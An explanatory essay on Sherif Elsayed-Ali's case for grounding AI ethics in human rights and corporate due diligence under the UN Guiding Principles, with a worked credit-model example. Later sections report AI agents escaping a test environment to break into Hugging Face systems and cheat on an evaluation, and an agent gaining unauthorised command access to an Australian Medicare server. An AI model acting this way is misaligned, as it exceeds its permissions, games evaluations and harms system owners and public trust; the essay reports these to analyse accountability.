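# Sherif Elsayed-Ali on corporate responsibility and human rights due diligence for AI companies

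## Who Sherif Elsayed-Ali is and what the UN Guiding Principles ask of companies

Sherif Elsayed-Ali is a human rights specialist who co-founded Amnesty Tech, Amnesty International's technology programme, and has since worked on AI and climate. In articles published in 2018, Elsayed-Ali argued that AI ethics should be based on international human rights standards rather than on values that vary between cultures. Companies that develop AI would then carry out human rights due diligence, a procedure the United Nations endorsed for all businesses in 2011. They would look for harm their systems may do to people's rights, act on what they find and answer for it publicly.

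### From refugee rights to AI and climate

Elsayed-Ali studied engineering and international law at the American University in Cairo and took a master's degree in public administration at Harvard Kennedy School, according to RightsCon's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, a speaker biography for the conference on human rights and technology. Elsayed-Ali directed Amnesty's work on refugees and migrants for several years, until June 2016, then moved to its global issues department, which was responsible for research and advocacy across borders. The author note to openDemocracy's *Human rights and artificial intelligence*, a reprint of one of the 2018 articles, lists Elsayed-Ali as the department's deputy director, while later biographies list the title as director.

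RightsCon credits Elsayed-Ali with founding Amnesty Tech, but *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*, CogX's biography for its technology festival, uses "co-founded". Elsayed-Ali also uses "co-founded" in a first-person profile for the World Economic Forum, which is the best reason to prefer it. None of the three sources gives a founding year.

Elsayed-Ali was still writing about Amnesty as "we" in August 2018, so the move to Element AI, a Canadian AI company, probably came after that. Elsayed-Ali started there as director of partnerships, working with other institutions on uses of AI for the public benefit, and later set up and led the company's AI for Climate practice. While at Element AI, Elsayed-Ali was also a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights and co-chaired the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on human rights and technology, an expert group. Elsayed-Ali has therefore worked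 on AI and human rights both at a campaigning organisation that puts pressure on companies and at a company that sold AI.

Elsayed-Ali then turned to climate work. In 2020 he co-founded Carbon Re and became its chief executive, according to The Org's *Sherif Elsayed-Ali*. The London company uses machine learning to cut emissions from heavy industry, starting with cement. Its first product simulates the chemistry and physics of a particular plant and recommends control settings that burn less fuel. Elsayed-Ali told Omaar in *5 Q's for Sherif Elsayed-Ali, Co-founder and CEO of Carbon Re* that the product could reduce fuel emissions by up to 20 percent in some plants.

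Elsayed-Ali no longer runs the climate company Carbon Re. In February 2025, the Arab News columnist page *Sherif Elsayed-Ali* listed Elsayed-Ali as the company's former head and as Executive Director of the Future of Technology Institute. The institute is the latest known affiliation, but the title may have changed since. An undated profile on The Org gives "Senior Fellow" at the top and "Executive Director" in the text below.

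### Three pillars

John Ruggie, a professor and the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights, developed the UN Guiding Principles over six years of research, consultation and trials with companies. The Human Rights Council endorsed them on 16 June 2011. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) contains 31 principles, each with a short commentary. They have three parts, usually called pillars: the state's duty to protect human rights, the company's responsibility to respect them, and access to remedy.

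The Guiding Principles begin with the duty of states to protect people in their territory or jurisdiction against abuse by others, including companies. A state is not automatically responsible for everything a private firm does, but it can breach its own obligations if it fails to take proper steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse. Ruggie recommended a "smart mix" of voluntary and mandatory measures, and expected more of states with closer ties to a business. A state that owns a company, or backs it with export credit or investment insurance, should take further steps, including requiring due diligence where appropriate. Governments should also use their own purchasing to promote respect for rights, for instance through contract terms.

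Every company has a responsibility to respect human rights, whatever its size, sector or ownership. This means avoiding harm to other people's rights and addressing harm in which the company is involved. The responsibility applies even where the state is unable or unwilling to meet its own obligations. It also goes further than obeying national law, so a company that complies fully with a weak statute may still fall short. It covers, at a minimum, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two international covenants of 1966 that turned the Declaration into treaty law, and the core labour conventions. A company may concentrate on the rights most at risk in its industry, but it should review all of them periodically. Good works, such as a technology company's charitable projects, do not offset a failure to respect rights in the main business.

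A company needs a public policy commitment approved at its most senior level, a due diligence process, and a way to provide remedy when harm occurs.

### Due diligence, step by step

Lawyers have long used "due diligence" to mean the care that a reasonable and prudent person would take in the circumstances. Most business readers will know it as the check a buyer makes for risks to itself before an acquisition. Human rights due diligence covers risks to other people. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide the UN human rights office wrote with Ruggie's collaboration, calls it an "ongoing management process". A company may run it inside its existing risk-management system, but only if that system covers more than risks to the company itself.

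Under Principle 17, due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new activity or relationship, because the structure of a contract can already raise or lower the risk. It should continue for as long as the activity does, and its complexity should match the company's size and the severity of the harm it might do. If a company has so many suppliers and customers that examining them all would be unreasonably hard, it should identify the areas of greatest risk and start there.

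Under Principle 18, a company studies the human rights situation before an activity starts, identifies who may be affected, lists the relevant rights and projects how the activity could harm those people. It should draw on internal or external human rights expertise and consult the people concerned directly, allowing for language and other barriers. Where that is impossible, independent experts and human rights defenders are a reasonable substitute. This step includes human rights impact assessments, which study how a particular product, project or use may affect people's rights. Ruggie wanted companies to repeat them before a product launch or entry into a new market, when conditions change, and at intervals throughout the activity.

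Under Principle 19, the company acts on the findings. Someone at the right level has to be responsible for the problem, with a budget and the authority to change decisions. A published assessment may accomplish little if the company describes a risk very well but gives nobody the power to do anything about it.

Under Principle 20, the company then tracks whether its response has worked, using both numbers and qualitative evidence, and asks the affected people as well as its own staff. It should take particular care over groups who already face a higher risk of marginalisation. Complaints are useful evidence because a pattern in them may reveal a fault that the original assessment missed.

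Under Principle 21, a company should be ready to explain publicly how it handles its effects on human rights, especially when affected people raise concerns, and should report formally if its operations carry a risk of severe harm. It should give outsiders enough information to judge whether its response was adequate. But the principle also protects "legitimate requirements of commercial confidentiality", and Ruggie did not say how to settle a conflict between disclosure and confidentiality. This is a considerable gap for companies whose main assets are proprietary software and data.

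### Which harms come first

A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make irreparable. Severity has three parts. *Scale* is how grave the harm is. *Scope* is how many people it affects or will affect. *Irremediable character*, as Ruggie called it, concerns how far the victims can be restored to a position at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts towards this only to the extent that it restores them.

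Elsayed-Ali discussed two uses of algorithms in 2018, mortgages and bail, that illustrate the third part. A bank that wrongly refuses a mortgage can often reopen the file and lend, though the house may have been sold by then. If a court wrongly keeps someone in jail because of a faulty risk score, it can release and compensate that person but cannot give back the time they spent there.

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the severity of an event by its probability. In the UN guide, severity is the predominant factor, and probability only sometimes helps decide the order in which a company addresses potential harms. An engineering team used to the ordinary method would have to rank faults differently, because a terrible outcome could no longer be given low priority just for being rare. The guide also lets a small company use simpler procedures than a large one, unless the harm it can do is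 severe.

### Causing, contributing and being linked

What a company has to do about a harm depends on how it is involved. Its "activities" include omissions, so failing to act can count as involvement.

| How the company is involved | What it should do about the harm | Does it owe remedy? |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | Stop or prevent it | Yes, alone or with others |
| It contributes to the harm | Stop or prevent its own contribution, and use its leverage to reduce what remains | Yes, alone or with others |
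| It does not contribute, but a business relationship links the harm directly to its operations, products or services | Use its leverage to prevent or reduce the harm; try to gain leverage if it has none; failing that, consider ending the relationship | No, though it may choose to help |

"Leverage" is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. A company with too little leverage might gain more by offering the other party training or incentives, or by working with other firms. Ending the relationship is a late resort, partly because doing so may itself hurt people, and the company should weigh that first. A relationship is "crucial" if it supplies something essential for which no reasonable alternative exists. A company may stay in a crucial relationship for a time, but the worse the abuse, the sooner it needs to see change. While it stays, it must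 be able to demonstrate its efforts and accept the legal, financial or reputational consequences.

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters a great deal for AI, because a developer builds a system and a deployer, such as a bank or a court, uses it on other people. If the system treats someone unjustly, the developer owes that person remedy only if it contributed to the harm, so it will prefer to describe its involvement as a direct link.

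### Remedy, and the limits of the text

Remedy means both the process of obtaining redress for a harm and the redress itself, which may be an apology, restitution, rehabilitation, compensation, a fine on the wrongdoer, or a guarantee that the harm will not happen again. States must make sure that victims have access to remedy through courts and other bodies, and should lower barriers such as cost and the difficulty of finding a lawyer. Companies should set up or join a complaints channel that people can use directly and early. Ruggie set eight criteria for these channels. These include that the intended users know about the channel and trust it, that each stage has an approximate timetable, and that the outcomes are consistent with human rights. A company may not use its own channel to stop anyone from going to court.

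The UN Guiding Principles are guidance, not a treaty, and bind no company by themselves. Ruggie stated in the opening pages that nothing in them creates new obligations in international law. The wording is consistent with this, since under Principle 1 states "must" protect human rights, while under Principle 11 companies "should" respect them. Human rights treaties generally place no direct legal obligations on companies either. A victim who wants to sue usually has to rely on national law, under which a record of due diligence may help the company defend itself but gives no automatic immunity. A parliament can turn parts of the procedure into law, but until one does, a company that ignores it risks its reputation and business relationships but perhaps nothing else.

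### Who wrote what

Elsayed-Ali states the position directly in two 2018 articles. *Why embracing human rights will ensure AI works for all* (2018) appeared on the World Economic Forum's website in April, with a note that the views were the author's alone. OpenGlobalRights published the second, *New human rights principles on artificial intelligence*, which openDemocracy reprinted. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists this second article under the heading *Toronto Declaration aims to put human rights front & centre* and dates it to 15 August 2018. The Forum's author page also lists a piece on planning for technological change. The most recent article, Elsayed-Ali (2025), is a Project Syndicate commentary on AI's negative effects on the climate, from the later part of Elsayed-Ali's career.

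Both 2018 articles explain documents that other people wrote or helped to write, and it is easy to credit Elsayed-Ali with too much. The April article presents four principles from the World Economic Forum white paper *How to Prevent Discriminatory Outcomes in Machine Learning*, which the Forum's Global Future Council on Human Rights for 2016–18 issued as a collective text. The council's co-chair, Erica Kochi, spoke for the paper in the press release from the World Economic Forum (2018), which does not mention Elsayed-Ali. In the April article, Elsayed-Ali attributes the recommendations to "a few people" and does not claim a part in them. Elsayed-Ali was therefore endorsing and explaining the council's principles.

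Elsayed-Ali was closer to the subject of the August article, which he wrote as a member of Amnesty's staff, using "we" for the decision to concentrate on discrimination. But the Toronto Declaration's *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*, the statement that Amnesty and Access Now led in May 2018, is a collective text. The Element AI report is also collective. According to Giving Compass, it summarises the discussions at a workshop that the company held with the Mozilla and Rockefeller foundations in October 2019. The shared work in this record consists of institutional documents like these, and includes no articles that Elsayed-Ali signed with a named colleague.

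## The argument for basing AI ethics on human rights

Elsayed-Ali never set the argument out in numbered steps, but the two articles of 2018 contain four premises:

1. AI can seriously harm people's rights, above all by repeating past discrimination.
2. The debate on AI ethics mentioned human rights only in passing.
3. Ethics that varies by culture gives people unequal protection from a technology that crosses borders.
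4. Human rights are the only internationally agreed framework of their kind, with decades of practice behind them.

Elsayed-Ali concludes that AI ethics should be based on human rights and that companies are accountable under them. The argument is Elsayed-Ali's own, although its second and third premises draw on what Amnesty's staff noticed when they began looking at AI.

### Harm and discrimination

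In the August article on openDemocracy, Elsayed-Ali writes that a machine learning system can discriminate because it learned from historical data that reflect unfair treatment, or because its designers made choices that bias the results, deliberately or not. The April article for the World Economic Forum gives over-policing of minority groups and discrimination in lending as examples of bias in the data. Neither article names a system that discriminated, so the premise rests on an explanation of how the harm could happen.

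Later writers supplied some of the missing detail. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, describes an error that can occur without biased data. When a public authority automates decisions on welfare or tax fraud, someone has to translate a legal rule into software, and a mistake in doing so can produce wrong decisions for people the rule was supposed to help. Jones (2023), in *AI governance and human rights*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, notes that courts have already decided cases about image databases and facial recognition on human rights grounds. The first premise is only that AI *can* do serious harm, and it is well supported.

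### A neglected framework, or a vague one?

In 2018, Amnesty's staff found genuine interest in AI ethics among academics and businesses, but these groups usually mentioned human rights only in passing, if at all. This had changed little by 2023. According to Jones, many sets of AI principles did not mention human rights at all, and of those that did, only around 15 percent used them as a framework. Software developers generally did not invite human rights specialists to their discussions. The main exceptions were the United Nations, the Council of Europe and the European Union.

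The second premise was true, but neglect alone does not show that a framework deserves more attention. Engineers might ignore human rights because they find them too vague to use. Jones replies that human rights law has a method for weighing competing interests. When the UN Human Rights Committee applies Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects peaceful assembly, it first asks whether a government has interfered with the right. If so, it asks whether the interference was lawful, and necessary and proportionate to a permitted aim such as public safety. Jones thinks similar reasoning would allow some facial recognition, if the people running it had good security reasons and kept it within proper limits.

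This test is more useful to a court judging a system than to an engineer building one. A developer cannot work out from the word "proportionate" what error rate is acceptable, or how much higher the rate may be for one group than for another. People applying the test in good faith can also disagree. Global Solutions Initiative's *Artificial Intelligence Needs an Ethics Framework* gives the example of a firm that warns people it will collect their data in a public space but does not ask for their consent. It is debatable whether this is an arbitrary interference with privacy.

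Smuha had considered the objection in an earlier paper, *Beyond a Human Rights–Based Approach to AI Governance*. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (2020), Smuha sees abstraction as an advantage because a general principle can cover unforeseen situations, but accepts that human rights give only an overall direction and that developers need more concrete rules. Elsayed-Ali acknowledged this need in August 2018, when he called for practical guidelines for engineers and product managers.

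### Ethics that changes at the border

Elsayed-Ali objected to the idea that AI ethics should depend on culture, because this "opens the door for differing standards" and unequal protection. He also thought the idea made little sense for a digital technology that crosses borders so easily. *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance* makes the related point that common standards would leave companies less to gain from regulatory arbitrage, the practice of taking advantage of differences between countries' rules.

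The premise is a good argument against relativism, the view that what counts as good AI varies with time and place. It is a weaker argument against relying on ethics in general, since someone can believe that certain ethical standards apply everywhere without basing them on human rights. Elsayed-Ali therefore also needs Jones's practical point that there is no international consensus on what AI ethics requires. The many published sets of principles differ in substance and terminology, so outsiders find it hard to hold a company to any of them, and courts do not award remedies for breaches of ethics.

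Human rights law also allows some variation. European courts call the discretion they leave to governments the "margin of appreciation". Governments have no discretion over torture or slavery, a narrow margin over general bans on protest, and a wider one over penalties for protesters who deliberately disrupt ordinary life. Human rights therefore set a minimum level of protection, and countries can differ above it.

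### How far states agree

In the April article, Elsayed-Ali calls human rights "the only internationally agreed" framework protecting freedom, justice, dignity and equality, and says it should be the core of AI ethics. The framework has broad international support. Every state has joined at least some of the core human rights treaties, and all members of the United Nations periodically review one another's human rights records.

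The agreement is weaker than those facts suggest. Jones, who defends the framework, admits that some governments seem less committed to universal rights than they were, at least in what they say. Governments that agree on a treaty may also disagree about what it means for AI. In 2025, the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights online, launched an updated statement on AI and human rights. At its launch, 21 countries backed it, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance efforts centre on human rights*. That is a small number compared with the United Nations' 193 members, although the statement was not designed as a worldwide vote.

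Some critics also consider human rights too Western. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute replies that countries from across the world accepted the Universal Declaration. This is not very convincing on its own, because much of Africa and Asia was under colonial rule in 1948 and had no vote. The later treaties are better evidence, since many former colonies joined them after independence.

The best defence of the fourth premise is a comparison with the alternative, a separate code of AI ethics. Governments negotiated for years to agree on the content of human rights, and Jones sees no evidence that they would find it easier to agree on a new code. Current international tensions make a new agreement even less likely. The human rights framework is imperfect, but it already has treaties, courts and review bodies, which give it a large advantage over a code that nobody has yet negotiated.

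### Harm to society as a whole

Smuha distinguishes three types of harm. If a biased facial recognition system leads to discrimination against one person, that is individual harm. The total harm to all the people it treats this way is collective harm. Societal harm affects even people who never come into contact with the system, because everyone has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

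Human rights law can miss societal harm because it usually relies on an individual to complain. Smuha gives three reasons why that person may never complain. They may not know that an AI system harmed them, or be unable to prove it. The harm to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a case. Or they may have agreed to the practice in return for some benefit, even though it harms others. For instance, a person who consents to political profiling may supply data that a campaign uses to manipulate somebody else.

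Smuha draws on environmental law. In the European Union, a polluting project may need an impact assessment that the public can comment on, an independent agency monitors the environment, and people can challenge some decisions without showing that they were personally harmed. Smuha recommends similar arrangements for AI but still regards human rights as essential. Smuha mainly criticizes relying on victims to sue. Human rights due diligence avoids part of this problem, because a company is supposed to look for harm before anyone complains. But a company that asks only whose rights its product affects could overlook a gradual loss of trust in elections or courts, especially if many companies each contribute a little. Lund, in *Collective Societal Risks*, finds a similar gap in EU rules, which focus on individual harm and miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

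Ethics can also deal with questions that human rights leave open. The Global Solutions Initiative points out that human rights offer little guidance on how much inequality a society should accept. Jones calls human rights "necessary but not sufficient" for AI governance and would add ethical principles. Even the right to an explanation, which Elsayed-Ali treats as basic in the April article, is not usually considered a human right in itself, though Jones thinks courts might derive it from existing rights to be given reasons for a decision and to contest that decision. Elsayed-Ali's claim that human rights should be the *core* of AI ethics is compatible with adding to them, and would fail only if human rights were supposed to replace ethics altogether.

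### Why companies are answerable

None of the four premises shows that companies have obligations to anyone. Elsayed-Ali bases those obligations on the responsibility to respect human rights in the UN Guiding Principles. Jones uses the same source to answer the objection that human rights are only about governments, but adds that companies' responsibilities are "only patchily understood".

Elsayed-Ali ends the April article more softly, concluding that businesses have a choice between short-term profit and making sure that their technology benefits society. This may have suited the World Economic Forum's readers, but calling it a choice places a weaker demand on businesses than calling it a responsibility.

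### Dystopian and utopian pictures

In April 2018 Elsayed-Ali wrote that both the benefits of AI and the "doomsday scenarios" were over-hyped. In August he added that dystopian and utopian visions of AI would distract people from its real risks and its useful applications. Other human rights advocates have taken a similar view. Nolan and Maryam (2024), who worked at Amnesty Tech, warned that discussion of AI safety must not come at the expense of accountability. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* went further and described the growing influence of some groups concerned with existential risk as a threat to governance based on human rights.

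Domino and Weedon make a related complaint in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, written in September 2026 after leaders of the top AI laboratories had warned of runaway systems and even human extinction. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that treating risk as a technical property of a model leaves the laboratories and their experts in charge of it, with less attention given to rights and remedy. In one of their examples, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. News coverage described a "rogue" agent, while an independent investigation listed several human design decisions that had contributed.

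This is a better argument than Elsayed-Ali's, because it explains how talk of catastrophe could weaken accountability and does not depend on the catastrophe being unlikely. But the Hugging Face incident is a problem for anyone who considers loss of control a distraction. Although human decisions contributed to the incident, the models did something their developer had not authorised.

The human rights framework also arguably gives companies reason to take catastrophic risk seriously. Human extinction would rank first on every measure of severity in the Guiding Principles, and it would violate everyone's right to life. Probability must matter too, because otherwise any imagined disaster would take priority over discrimination that is happening now. But a company that has already seen its agents act outside their permissions has reason to investigate what more capable agents might do.

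Elsayed-Ali came close to this point in the April article, which says that AI's most important new challenge is probably its ability to make complex decisions without human input. In February 2025, however, he wrote that "we are nowhere near a superintelligent AGI" (artificial general intelligence far beyond human ability). That is a poor reason to set the risk aside in late 2026, when AI agents have already broken into real systems without anyone telling them to.

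### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI was running the agent internally, without its public models' usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare website's server without a password. It read parts of internal files and created a small test file.

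OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. The company did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the event, when it emailed a public tip-off address. Staff at the responsible agency saw the message the next day, and the Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The incident exposed a weakness in a health agency's website and so created a privacy risk, but the evidence does not show a privacy breach. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said that the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI also found no evidence of access to patient records.

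That makes it a hard case for Elsayed-Ali's argument. A test for discrimination would not have found the problem, and there is no obvious victim who could bring a human rights claim. The harm was mainly to the public's interest in secure government systems, which is close to what Smuha means by societal harm. It was also a small-scale example of the kind of failure of control that concerns people worried about catastrophic risk.

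Yet the delay was a failure of accountability, and the human rights approach is useful here. OpenAI was both developer and deployer, so it could not blame a customer. A company that took due diligence seriously would have looked for such behaviour earlier and promptly told those affected. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and said it should have responded better.

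Australia's response addresses both failures. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports plans for a regulator that would enforce security standards and require rapid notice when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. A government review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It is unclear whether the original breach was illegal. The case suggests that controlling AI and holding companies accountable depend on each other, and that Elsayed-Ali was wrong to the extent that he treated the darker scenarios as a distraction.

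### Positive uses and climate costs

Elsayed-Ali has consistently argued that AI can also benefit people. The 2018 articles mention faster diagnosis, drug discovery and lower power consumption. In July 2019 he discussed AI's positive effects on human rights, and the role of business, on *AI for Good* (2019), a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. By then he worked at Element AI, which was also working on beneficial uses of AI through a lab called AI for Good.

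The 2025 climate column is more critical of technology companies. Elsayed-Ali attacks the utopian claim that AI will solve climate change, and this time he cites figures. Google's carbon dioxide emissions had risen 48 percent since 2019 and Microsoft's 29 percent since 2020, largely because of data centres. He asks governments to make the largest data centre operators disclose emissions based on the electricity they actually use, and to tax those emissions.

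The column does not develop the argument about corporate responsibility. It never mentions human rights or due diligence, and it proposes that governments impose requirements on companies, rather than that companies examine their own effects on people. Elsayed-Ali could have made the connection to human rights. Smuha, for example, cites the Dutch *Urgenda* case of 2019, in which campaigners used human rights law to make a government cut emissions faster.

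## What due diligence would require of an AI developer

In his 2018 articles, Elsayed-Ali says companies should carry out due diligence but gives engineers little procedure to follow. For procedure, he relies on the World Economic Forum's white paper on discrimination in machine learning and the Toronto Declaration, both collective documents from the spring of 2018.

### The white paper's principles

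The World Economic Forum's human rights council proposed four principles in March 2018, and Elsayed-Ali explained them in an article for the Forum that April.

*Active inclusion* means taking account of everyone a system will affect. A diagnostic tool, for example, should allow for differences between populations, age groups and environments. Elsayed-Ali also wanted more diverse development teams. *Fairness* means correcting bias in the training data and designing the algorithm to counter it. The *right to understanding* means that people should know when AI makes or informs a decision about them, and be able to get an explanation. The developer is partly responsible for this, because a bank that buys proprietary software may have no idea how it works. *Access to redress* means clear procedures for appeal and an adequate remedy for wrong decisions. As part of this, Elsayed-Ali wanted developers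 to test their applications regularly for discriminatory trends and correct any they find.

Nothing shows that Elsayed-Ali helped the council write these principles. The council also recommended that companies identify human rights risks, act on them and be open about both, according to extracts in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *New report outlines recommendations on integrating human rights into machine learning*. Two months later, the Toronto Declaration set out almost the same steps.

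### The Toronto Declaration

Five policy specialists from Amnesty and Access Now led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration. Elsayed-Ali was not one of them, but the Declaration's *Authors* page lists him on a seven-member steering committee that helped shape the text's content and purpose. He also attended the drafting day on 15 May 2018, when about thirty people edited sections of the text at the Toronto offices of Element AI, where he later worked. One of the company's senior researchers took part.

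Amnesty International's *Toronto Declaration* applies human rights due diligence to private companies that develop or deploy machine learning. Under the declaration, companies should first look for discriminatory outcomes, including indirect ones, where a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage. They should also consult affected groups and independent experts in human rights and machine learning.

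Developers should then correct for discrimination in the model's design, its training data and its effects. If a system carries a significant risk of human rights abuse, they should submit it to an independent audit. If the risk is too high or impossible to mitigate, they should not deploy it in that context. This rule matters most because without it a developer could complete every other step and still release a harmful product.

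Companies should also disclose how they looked for risks, what they found and what they did about it. The wording on technical details is more cautious. Where there is a risk of discrimination, disclosure "may include" a specification of the system, with samples of the training data and their sources. Finally, companies should help people obtain remedy, for example through an independent complaints process with named staff responsible for it and a route to the courts.

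### A credit model, step by step

In an invented example, a developer sells a bank a model that decides who gets a loan. Of 10,000 applicants, 8,000 belong to group A and 2,000 to group B, and half of each group would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved | 4,800 (60%) | 840 (42%) |
| Would repay, but refused | 400 (10%) | 250 (25%) |
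| Would not repay, but approved | 1,200 (30%) | 90 (9%) |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 83% |

To **identify** the problem, the developer has to compare the model's errors for the two groups. Checking only accuracy would miss it, because the model is slightly more accurate for group B. A good borrower in group B is two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in group A. The two groups repay at the same rate, so the bank cannot defend this by calling group B riskier. If the repayment rates differed, the developer would face a harder choice, because no imperfect model could equalise the rates of wrongful refusals, wrongful approvals and defaults among approved borrowers all at once.

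The developer also needs to know who belongs to which group, which may mean collecting sensitive data. Consultation might then reveal the cause of a disparity between groups. One plausible cause, given in the World Economic Forum's press release (2018), is that an algorithm trained mostly on urban customers may unfairly exclude rural applicants, who have less digital infrastructure.

**Prevent.** The developer could adjust the model until both groups had group A's error rates. The bank would then lend to 150 more people in group B who would repay, but also to 210 more who would not. It would lose money on those 210 loans, which may harm the borrowers too. Better data on group B would be preferable, because it could help the model tell good borrowers from bad ones. An independent auditor should check the result before the sale. If the gap remained, the developer should not sell the model for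 this purpose.

When tracking outcomes in practice, the bank would have only part of the table's data, because it learns whether approved applicants repay but not whether refused ones would have. It would still see that 25 percent of its approved borrowers in group A default, compared with about 11 percent in group B. This suggests that the model applies a stricter standard to group B, but doesn't prove it. To measure wrongful refusals, the bank could lend to a small random sample of the people the model rejects. Counting complaints could mislead the bank, since group A has more wrongly refused people in total.

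The developer should disclose the error rates for each group to the bank, and publish them with the data sources and the steps taken to reduce the gap between groups. It should use artificial records as samples of the training data, because publishing real loan files would violate the applicants' privacy.

**Remedy.** Suppose the developer skipped the comparison and the bank used the model. The bank refused 1,160 people in group B and does not know which 250 of them would have repaid. Because it made the decisions, it owes all 1,160 people notice and a fresh review by a person. It also owes loans to those it wrongly refused and compensation for losses such as a missed house purchase. The 400 good borrowers it wrongly refused in group A did not face the same discrimination, but they should be able to appeal too.

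The developer contributed to the harm by selling a model with a fault it could have measured. It owes a corrected model, a warning to every other bank that uses the old one, and a share of the cost of the reviews and compensation. Its share would be smaller if it had disclosed the gap and told the bank not to use the model until the gap was fixed. If the bank had created the gap by changing the settings, the developer might be only directly linked to the harm and owe no remedy.

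### Other kinds of assessment

A developer might reply that it already assesses its products. Several procedures have similar names, but they look for different problems.

| Assessment | Main question | What it might find in the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment | How could this product or use affect any of people's rights? | Group B's good borrowers face more refusals and have no way to appeal |
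| Data protection impact assessment | Does the handling of personal data put people at high risk? | The bank collects more data than it needs or stores it insecurely |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | What could this automated system do to the people it makes decisions about? | Error rates differ between groups |
| Model safety evaluation | What dangerous things can the model do, or tend to do? | Probably nothing |

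These types of assessment overlap. EU law requires data protection assessments to consider risks to people's "rights and freedoms", so a thorough one could cover discrimination. Algorithmic impact assessments vary widely, and the Declaration's drafters cited a version designed for public agencies. A human rights impact assessment starts from the people affected and all their rights, so it is the broadest of these procedures but also the easiest to do vaguely.

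A developer of advanced models needs both human rights due diligence and safety evaluations. Interviews with affected groups would not have predicted the Medicare breach, but testing the agent might have. The developer should also treat the results of its safety evaluations as evidence about risks to people's rights.

### Harm that nobody foresaw

In January 2019, Elsayed-Ali and Alexa Koenig, then executive director of the Human Rights Center at Berkeley's law school, argued in *We can't future-proof technology. But here are 5 ways to forward plan* that no one can know all the unintended consequences of a technology. They still thought it critical to consider indirect effects, but wanted laws and policies that could respond quickly to surprises.

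This is a problem for due diligence, which starts by predicting harm. But many harms from AI are familiar. The developer of the credit model needed only a test that compared the groups to find the gap. Uncertainty about distant effects does not excuse skipping such a test. Because of that uncertainty, though, a good result shows only that the company looked for certain harms under certain conditions.

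Monitoring can catch some of the rest. The Declaration calls for checks throughout a system's life, partly because of feedback loops. If the bank refuses good borrowers in group B, they never build a repayment record with it, and the next model will have even less evidence that they repay.

A company can also release a system gradually. *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), by the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, recommends that companies using AI in their own human rights checks do this and also run adversarial tests for unexpected risks. A trial of the credit model on 500 applicants would wrongly refuse about 12 good borrowers in group B instead of 250, but the gap would be harder to detect in such a small sample.

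Monitoring finds harm only after it has begun. Where a mistake would be irreversible, uncertainty is therefore a reason to hold the system back.

Assessment and monitoring can miss harms, which then need a remedy. Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that causes harm should help put it right, even if it follows good practices and did not foresee the harm. The Working Group adds that people need to know when an organisation has used AI on them, and that shifting the burden of proof to companies and public authorities could help victims.

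Elsayed-Ali and Koenig had a broader idea of remedy, which included retraining, better unemployment benefits or some form of basic income in response to large job losses from automation. Governments would deliver most of this, but companies would help pay, especially if they caused the harm and made money from it. This is closer to a tax than to due diligence, and it goes beyond the Guiding Principles because losing a job to automation does not necessarily violate anyone's rights.

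### Models with countless uses

Unlike the credit model, which has one purpose, a general-purpose model may be used for tutoring, recruitment and medical advice, and its developer will never hear of most of these uses.

In a 2025 report on technology companies, the UN human rights office recommended effective complaints channels and due diligence throughout the life of an AI system, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *artificial intelligence (AI)*. Another UN report that year, by the Working Group, covered states and businesses that buy AI without developing it, and focused mainly on systems designed for specific tasks.

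The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights holds that a buyer remains responsible for how it uses a system that someone else built. But complex supply chains make it unclear who is answerable for harm. Spain's football league, for instance, faced a fine for allegedly introducing biometric identification in stadiums without a data protection assessment, and replied that it was not responsible for processing the data. The Working Group suggests that buyers work together to press developers, and demand documents that help explain a system. In high-risk settings, it would put transparency ahead of trade secrets, a firmer position than that of the Guiding Principles, which protect commercial confidentiality.

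Buyers often have little leverage, though. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and less able to spot risks. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

B-Tech is the UN human rights office's project on applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies. It found that thorough due diligence by companies that build advanced foundation models, the general models on which others build products, would give everyone else a basis for managing risk. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* lists this among the project's main findings. *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, by the consultancy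 BSR, covers the whole chain, from suppliers and foundation model developers to downstream developers, deployers and individual users.

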